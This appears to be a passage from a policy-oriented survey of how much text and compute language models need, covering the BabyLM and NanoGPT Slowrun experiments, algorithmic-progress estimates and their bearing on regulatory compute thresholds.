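From this arithmetic, Patel infers that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether". People would then have different values of α, β, A and B, or follow a different formula. Small changes in these values can greatly change how much data a model needs. If β were 0.41 instead of 0.28 and nothing else changed, a model of Chinchilla's size could reach Chinchilla's loss with 200 million tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Its training compute would fall in proportion, from 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to 8.4 × 10^19. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods that raise both exponents, and the theory they cite limits β to about 0.5 for training of this general kind.

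In practice the other values would probably change too. When Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit, β went up but B became five times larger, which cancelled much of the benefit. The example shows only that the formula does not rule out a learner that needs little text and little compute.

The best reply to Patel is that the brain is outside the range where anyone has tested the formula. A person with 100 trillion synapses who takes in 200 million tokens has two tokens for every million synapses, compared with Chinchilla's 20 tokens for every parameter. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an online essay, proposes that people are sample-efficient because they have so many synapses for each token. It suggests training enormous models on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step, and predicts savings in both text and compute. If that is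 right, people might be on the same curve as machines, but far from the point where developers train their models.

The little evidence available from that end of the range is discouraging. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others with similar compute, and nobody knows why. Adding parameters under the usual training method therefore seems to worsen results when text is scarce. The essay proposes a different training method as well as a larger model, so this doesn't refute it, but the gain would have to come from the method. The essay and Patel largely agree on that point.

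Calculation can't settle how much compute a learner as sample-efficient as a person would need. It can give the compute for a design once someone has specified the model's size, the number of passes over the data and the work per token. A new learning method that left models at Chinchilla's size could need less than 10^20 FLOP, far below every threshold, while one that needed a brain-sized model and a hundred passes would need more than 10^25. These estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000 because we don't know how such a learner would work.

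## Experiments that train language models on little text

Researchers have tested part of this directly by training models on about as many words as a person takes in and looking for better ways to use them. The models are tiny by frontier standards, so the experiments are inexpensive. The experiments also show how much compute a method uses to save a given amount of text.

### The BabyLM Challenge

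In the annual BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of text that resembles what a child hears and reads, though entrants may use their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the 2025 collection as about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, with adult conversation making up the rest.

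The tests cover several abilities. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and the model should assign a higher probability to the correct one. GLUE and SuperGLUE test reading and inference after extra training on each task. EWoK tests everyday knowledge of the world. Newer tests compare models with people, for example by checking whether people read more slowly at words to which a model assigns low probability.

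Changes to a model's design or training task have done best in every round. ELC-BERT won the main text tracks in 2023, and GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, won them in 2024. In 2025 the organisers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests in the 100-million-word track, and no new entry beat it. The winning entry, a diffusion model that learns to restore text with many of its words hidden, averaged 58.4. A plain GPT-2 with about as many parameters as GPT-BERT averaged 55.4. In the 10-million-word track, a model whose training focused on the words that were hardest for it narrowly beat GPT-BERT, by 58.3 to 57.3.

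On BLiMP, some entries roughly matched Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE they did worse than both Llama and people, and on EWoK they scored only slightly better than guessing. Models seem to need little text to learn grammar but much more to learn about the world. In a 2025 paper, Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were also far behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

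The organisers had hoped to test entries by prompting them, without extra training, but dropped the plan because models trained on so few words could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier research they cite found that the internal mechanism for such learning appears only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, five to ten times Frank's upper estimate of how much language a person takes in by age 20.

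Training methods based on how children learn have mostly disappointed. Curriculum learning, which moves from simple text to harder text, was again the most popular approach in 2025 but did not produce the best models. Adding pictures did not help either. No entry beat the organisers' picture-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.7 for the better baseline. The organisers' image data may be partly responsible. In another track, a larger model could respond to text written by the model being trained, as a parent might. The winner averaged 54.4, just above the track's baseline and well below GPT-BERT, which learned only from reading text.

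In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, entries that made more passes over their training text scored higher, which favoured teams with more hardware. For 2025 the organisers limited training in the 100-million-word track to a billion words, or ten passes. Under that limit, Charpentier and colleagues found little connection between compute and score, except in the track with a teacher model. Their larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, more than 80,000 times below the lowest European threshold. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 therefore came from a better method rather than more passes or a larger model.

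The fourth round, at the EMNLP 2026 conference, keeps both word limits. BabyLM has added a multilingual track with tests in English, Dutch and Chinese, and moved pictures and teacher feedback into the main tracks. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for papers, describes the aim as to find out how a computer can learn language from limited input, and invites ideas from cognitive science and engineering.

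### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and his colleagues at Stanford cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. They therefore fixed the amount of text, at 200 million tokens in most experiments (Patel's total for a person), and let compute grow.

With the usual training method, more passes over the text and larger models helped only until the models began to memorise it. Their loss on unseen text then rose, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that only patterns that recur in the text keep their influence. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With tuned weight decay, loss fell steadily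 as models grew.

The researchers gained more by training an ensemble: they trained the same model several times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different features of the text, so their errors partly cancel out. Together, three models of 300 million parameters beat the projected limit for a single model of any size.

The 5.17-fold saving in text is also a projection, for infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and achieved a 3.75-fold saving. Both savings are relative to an ordinary recipe that already repeats its text as often as repetition helps, so they come on top of the benefit of repetition.

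An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to process every request, and distillation reduces that compute. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over a single model. Even distilling one model into a new model of the same size lowered the loss, although the new model saw no additional human writing.

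Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, together averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths tests, while one copy trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2 per cent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from better settings. Smaller training batches alone raised a single model's average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and they might have improved the larger run too. Four copies also beat the larger run. If each of the four made no more than four passes over its text, together they processed fewer than 73 billion tokens, so this saving may have required no extra compute.

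### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same question into an open contest in February. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The name plays on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which text is unlimited and the fastest run wins. Some tracks limit entrants to eight Nvidia H100 chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours. The only cap in the unlimited track is a nominal 64 chips for a week.

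The first baseline, a single model of 2.7 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264 the next day. Over the following weeks, contributors trained each new model partly on the previous one's predictions. They also ran some of the middle layers several times on each token, a technique called looping that adds computation without adding parameters. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, totaling 18 billion parameters, had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. The record loss was 3.045 that day and 3.001 by 23 April.

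In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Q Labs, reported in *q0* a loss of 2.987, which they equate to a 12.9-fold saving in text. They save many copies of a model during one long training run. Each cycle starts with large training steps, which move the model away from its previous solution. The steps then gradually shrink until the model settles, and the team saves a copy. Each new copy also learns from the one before it. A short calculation on held-out text then sets the weight of each copy's predictions. No model trains on the held-out text, so it brings the method's total to slightly more than 100 million tokens. The record result used five such training runs side by side, which together made 960 passes over the text and produced 480 copies.

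This saving is larger than the 8.5-fold limit from the Chinchilla formula, which does not apply to ensembles or repeated reading. However, Q Labs measures savings against a weak baseline that reads its text once, and simple rereading accounts for much of the improvement. In Mandal and colleagues' own tests without an ensemble, one pass gave a loss of 3.802 and four passes gave 3.365. They also found diminishing returns. Raising the number of passes from 256 to 960 used almost four times as much compute but increased the saving only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

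### What the savings cost in compute

The table gives estimates of the compute used to get the best-documented results. For comparison, it also gives the compute that would be needed to train a single model the size of one ensemble member for one pass over the larger amount of text.

| Result | Saving in text | Compute used (FLOP) | One model, more text (FLOP) | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
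| Kim and colleagues, five models | 3.75-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^18 | about 20-fold |
| Slowrun, 19 March 2026 | 10-fold | about 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^19 | about 100-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues, June 2026 | 12.9-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^19 | about 170-fold |

The figure for Kim's ensemble assumes that each model made 16 passes over its text, the number implied by the paper's tuning rule. The extra compute listed in that row is probably too high, because the ordinary recipe used for comparison also rereads its text. If it did so eight times, the ensemble used about three times as much compute as that recipe.

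The March figure is estimated from the hardware. Sixteen H100s could perform at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in about 44 hours, and the estimate assumes that the run achieved about 40 per cent of that. The June figure comes from the rule of six, increased because ten of the model's 30 layers run five times on each token. It leaves out the compute used to make the predictions that each copy learns from, which could add as much as a third.

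Q Labs' own figures suggest that the March record used even more compute to make up for having less text. A single pass over 100 million tokens by its small baseline model takes about a hundredth of the compute of the one-hour track, or 0.08 chip-hours. A pass over ten times as much text would therefore take about 0.8 chip-hours, compared with roughly 700 for the record. At the price Q Labs gives for its first entry, the pass would cost about $1.50 and the record about $1,300.

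All three results therefore saved text by using much more compute. This was partly built into the experiments, since the researchers assumed that compute was plentiful and had little reason to look for methods that save both text and compute. The extra compute needed to save text has also fallen quickly. Mandal and colleagues needed only about 56 passes to match an ensemble that had made 256. In Slowrun's one-hour track, where compute is capped, the record fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, so better methods saved some text with little or no extra compute.

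### From millions of tokens to trillions

Slowrun's models remain very limited. The June record-holder scored 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 68 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing would score 50 per cent. Loss and test scores improved together, which suggests the gains are real, but these tests don't measure the abilities that worry regulators, such as writing working attack software.

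The savings may not hold for larger amounts of text. Kim and colleagues still found savings of about five-fold when they repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict roughly constant savings beyond that. But they describe those curves as noisy, and Apertus was trained on about 10,000 times as much text. Qin and colleagues found that compute becomes a weaker substitute for text as models grow, which suggests that the savings could shrink. Q Labs calls the question open.

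Even if the savings did hold, the extra compute would be hard to supply at the frontier. If a tenfold saving in text still took a hundred times as much compute, a developer matching Apertus with 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24. That would move the run from below 10^25 FLOP to above 10^26, provided that the rule counted every model in the ensemble.

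Looping is the main exception, and researchers have tested it on much more text. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compared models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained well past the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Models that ran their layers twice and trained on 80 tokens per parameter matched ordinary models trained on 160, using fewer FLOP. Running the layers four times lowered the loss further but gave less improvement per FLOP. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) reports that a 700-million-parameter looped model needed two-thirds as many tokens as its comparison model to reach the same training loss, in runs of up to 400 billion tokens, 4,000 times what Slowrun allows. These savings are more likely to hold at the frontier, but they are at most about twofold, and the legal thresholds are at least ten times apart.

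### Start-ups that want much larger gains

A 12.9-fold saving is small compared with the gap of at least 20,000-fold between people and frontier models. Some start-ups have raised money to look for methods that would close much more of that gap. The best funded of those that focus on data is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith started in late 2025. It announced a $180 million first round on 28 January 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion.

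The lab wants to train models with less data and less compute. If it succeeded at both, its models could fall below the thresholds, unlike the Slowrun ensembles, which use more compute to make up for having less data. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that even 10 per cent more performance from each chip would be very valuable, and the lab has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Improving chip performance is a much more modest goal than matching human sample efficiency, and it would make each FLOP cheaper without reducing the number of FLOP a model needs.

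*Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by the lab's investor Sequoia, describes a research strategy that includes five- to ten-year bets, many with a low chance of working. The lab has no product on sale and has kept its specific research directions secret, so outsiders have no results to compare with those of BabyLM or Slowrun.

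## Experiments that measure how much compute better algorithms save

Some methods, unlike the Slowrun ensembles, let a model reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by training two versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing how much compute each needs.

### Testing one change at a time

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. To measure how much compute a new optimiser saves, a researcher trains one model with the old optimiser and one with the new, then compares the compute each used to reach the same loss. If the old optimiser used 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the new one used 10^16, the new one needs a third of the compute at that loss. Repeating the comparison with models of several sizes shows whether the saving holds for larger runs.

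In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT researcher Hans Gundlach and colleagues applied this method to the main changes in language models since 2012. They started from a small modern version, with 3.6 million parameters, of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced innovations with their older alternatives, retuned the size of the training steps each time, and measured the compute needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

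| Innovation | What it changes | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser | Sets a separate step size for each parameter | just under 2-fold |
| Earlier normalisation | Rescales numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
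| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the step size changes during training | under 1.05-fold |

The savings from individual innovations do not multiply. Multiplying the savings from the last four gives about 3.4-fold, but a model without any of them needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Removing one part from a system built around it makes that part look more valuable than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

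The full modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Some changes are hard to test on tiny models, so the team took estimates from other studies, including a saving of about twofold for mixture-of-experts models. Together, these changes multiplied the total saving by less than 10, which left it under 100-fold. An earlier estimate, based on released models, had put algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

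### Savings that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by repeating the comparison at larger sizes. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 11 million. The transformer's compute saving over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A saving that grows with compute is called a scale-dependent gain.

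The cause is a difference in the slopes of the two scaling curves. The team fitted this formula to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss of a perfect predictor on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer's loss therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The saving is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Continuing the curves gives a saving of about 90-fold at 10^18 FLOP and nearly 8,000-fold at 10^23.

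Few other changes behaved like this. A transformer without four later innovations had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope. The other exception was the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann's. At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. The two perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP, but by 2 × 10^23 FLOP Hoffmann's reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

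With these gains included, the ICML 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for 6,930-fold progress between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. Nearly 90 per cent of this progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the transformer and Hoffmann's correction.

This result depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the team extended the curves to about 10^23, a million times further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which otherwise finds the argument persuasive, calls this "heroically extrapolating". A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and tests how sensitive it is to the slopes. Making the difference between the exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold,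 or between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year over 11 years. The annual rate thus varies much less than the total, provided the curves stay straight. Nobody has trained a large LSTM to check. The experiments do show directly that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but how large it becomes at the frontier is uncertain.

The measured saving depends on the choice of comparison as much as on the length of the curves. If a developer trains a larger transformer each year and nobody invents anything, the saving over an LSTM still grows, but there is no algorithmic progress relative to an ordinary transformer. Steven Byrnes takes a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he describes the record as the transformer plus perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm.

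### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a second measurement that needs no extrapolation. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

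*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that fewer FLOP explained almost all of the speedup. Everything else, including keeping the chips busier, which saves time but not training compute, contributed only about 1.1-fold.

Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. Over the 22 months of the contest alone, the rate would be more than sixfold a year. The longer period is fairer because many early records used already published techniques. METR attributes 6.7-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to ideas imported directly from elsewhere and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest. The 1.6-fold annual rate is also close to the 1.58-fold a year that the MIT experiments imply for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP.

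That match is only partly reassuring, because for 2019 to 2023, the years that both methods cover, the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold progress and the MIT experiments only 2.85-fold. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their models to this one benchmark, using tricks that work only at its scale, and that the MIT experiments missed some real innovations. The contest's founder has also said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work in larger models.

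The speedrun holds the text constant, so it cannot measure progress from better data. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but the estimate relies on patchy information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they saved about 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two savings. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small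 models most, since large models can also learn from poor text. If so, the data saving would be smaller at the frontier.

### What scale-dependent gains mean for limits on compute

The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about five years if it falls 1.6-fold a year, and in about three years if it falls 2.2-fold a year. How quickly a threshold becomes outdated therefore depends on which rate applies to the models it covers, and the fitted curves suggest that the rate differs with the size of the developer.

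Suppose two developers switch from LSTMs to transformers, one training with 10^18 FLOP and the other with 10^23. The smaller developer gets a model as good as an LSTM trained with about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, and the larger one gets the equivalent of about 8 × 10^26. The larger developer's advantage grows from 100,000 times as much compute to the equivalent of almost 9 million times as much.

A cap on training compute would therefore keep developers at today's scale and deny them most of the benefit of any innovation whose gains grow with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, concludes that a cap would last longer than estimates of a threefold annual fall in compute requirements suggest. That conclusion also weakens the case for restricting research in addition to training. Conversely, a policy that let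 training runs grow while trying to stop algorithmic progress would probably fail, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. Forethought estimates that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at today's scale.

Thresholds do not get the same protection from a change of design. By the same curves, a transformer needs only about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10^23, or roughly a six-hundredth of the compute. A threshold set at 10^23 with LSTMs in mind would therefore have missed equally good transformers. The saving is largest for the most capable LSTMs, the models such a threshold is meant to catch. Scale-dependent gains are reassuring only as long as developers keep the transformer. If a successor had a steeper curve, thresholds based on transformers could quickly become outdated.

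It is also unclear how many recent advances are scale-dependent. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a saving of about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10^20, with larger savings in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold saving. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but nobody has measured how its saving in compute changes with scale. It seems to work poorly on small models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success.

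### How much compute it takes to find an innovation

A compute cap could also slow progress by leaving researchers too little compute for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used by the experiments in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

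Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, less than a thousandth of the lowest European threshold. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some of these needed many chips to test. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, or to eight H100s. The speedrun supports this, since its contestants work with eight H100s and one of them invented Muon, an optimiser later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

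These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovations built on, and most later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than the figures show. The figures also come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and researchers under a cap would probably use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow research.

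Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is compatible with the MIT findings, because benefiting from an algorithm can take much more compute than discovering it. A cap might let researchers discover an algorithm as important as the transformer on a few chips, but prevent them from training a model large enough to get its full benefit.

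### Whether AI researchers could get round the limit

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes the systems better at improving it further. If compute efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, and compute limits could become outdated much faster than past rates suggest.

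The main objection is that some gains depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI argues that earlier estimates credited research effort with savings that came partly from larger training runs, and so overstated what more researchers could achieve alone. Testing ideas also takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

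AI researchers might get round this by finding many small gains that do not depend on scale, or by recognising from small experiments which ideas will work in large ones. They might also concentrate on better data and training tasks, to which the objection may apply less. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past data improvements were the kind that automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. Epoch AI's essay doubts that such gains are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but does not rule them out.

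Tests of AI agents working alone have given modest results. In July, METR (2026) set agents to improve the speedrun and compared them with human contestants, who needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The best agents were better value than people only on budgets of up to about $3,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, which suggests compute was the main constraint. But METR thought cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the agents' best results, so a lack of good ideas also limited them.

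Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt, on a version of the contest in which entrants mainly change the optimiser to reduce the number of training steps. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and cut the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, enough for at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. In the company's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so newer models are finding larger gains. Tuning an optimiser is still a narrow task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best agent achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of chip time.

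By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew on a METR investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires capabilities to improve, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI and not extra compute.

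These findings can both be right, because the tests measure agents working alone, while staff at AI companies direct the agents they use. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic also has far more compute for experiments than a developer under a strict cap would, so its speed-up does not show how fast AI researchers could work on a few chips.

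## Estimates from released models: how fast the compute for a given capability falls

Experiments measure only the changes that researchers think to test, mostly on small models. A released model reflects everything its developer did, including better data, post-training and distillation. Several researchers have therefore compared models from different years to estimate how fast the compute for a given capability falls. Their central estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold in the experiments.

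### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The estimates differ partly because "algorithmic progress" has two meanings. Aaron Scher separates them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model has already reached. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. To measure progress at the frontier, researchers have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new ability, and they have to extrapolate because nobody has trained models that way.

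Catch-up progress is easier to observe and probably faster. Later developers know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Catch-up progress also matters more for a compute threshold, because it determines how soon a much smaller training run can match a dangerous ability that first appeared in a very large one.

Researchers estimate these rates in two ways. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to their compute over time. If the least compute needed went from 10^25 FLOP one January to 10^24 the next, it fell tenfold in a year. The other is to fit a formula linking ability, compute and date to all the models, not just those that set a record for low compute. This uses more of the data, but the estimate will be wrong if the formula poorly describes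 how models improve.

### A fitted formula for 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who used the second method. They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough detail to use 231 of them. They measured ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), on three standard collections of text. Then they added time to the Chinchilla formula:

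loss = A / (N × g^t)^α + B / (D × h^t)^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year, models become g times as efficient in their use of parameters and h times as efficient in their use of text. If g were 1.5, a model trained two years later would perform as if it had 2.25 times as many parameters. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h each year.

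Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave nearly the same median but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With updated data, the interval for the yearly fall widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

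Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold total that the MIT researchers later tried to explain with experiments. Ho and colleagues were wary of this total because no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving in compute. They also warned that some innovations work only at certain scales. They estimated that more compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in models over the period, and better algorithms for the rest.

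### Lines through the cheapest models

The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, so Scher looked at models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using compute figures from an Epoch AI database. Scher measured ability with the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index.

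The compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line. Scher averaged the lines, weighting each by its reliability, and got 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title. Scher's personal estimate, which also takes earlier work into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. For this pair, the compute needed for a given capability fell at a rate of at least 40-fold a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which explains some of its lead, but the two models also performed very similarly before post-training. The newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens for each answer.

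### One scale for many tests

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, since the best models soon answer nearly every question. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by putting models and tests on one scale, which Epoch AI now updates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. The score is 50 per cent when the two are equal and follows an S-shaped curve as the gap changes. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

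To estimate algorithmic progress, they then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

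The result is very sensitive to k. The first two generations of Llama give estimates of fivefold and fourfold, Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold. Each generation had only four models. Ho and colleagues suspected that the Llama 3.1 figure was wrong but found no good reason to exclude it.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates about 6.3-fold in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. The table shows how long the compute would take to fall tenfold under each of the main estimates.

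| Estimate | Fall in compute each year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Ho's 2026 review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
| Scher, median line | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 on single lines | 10 months |
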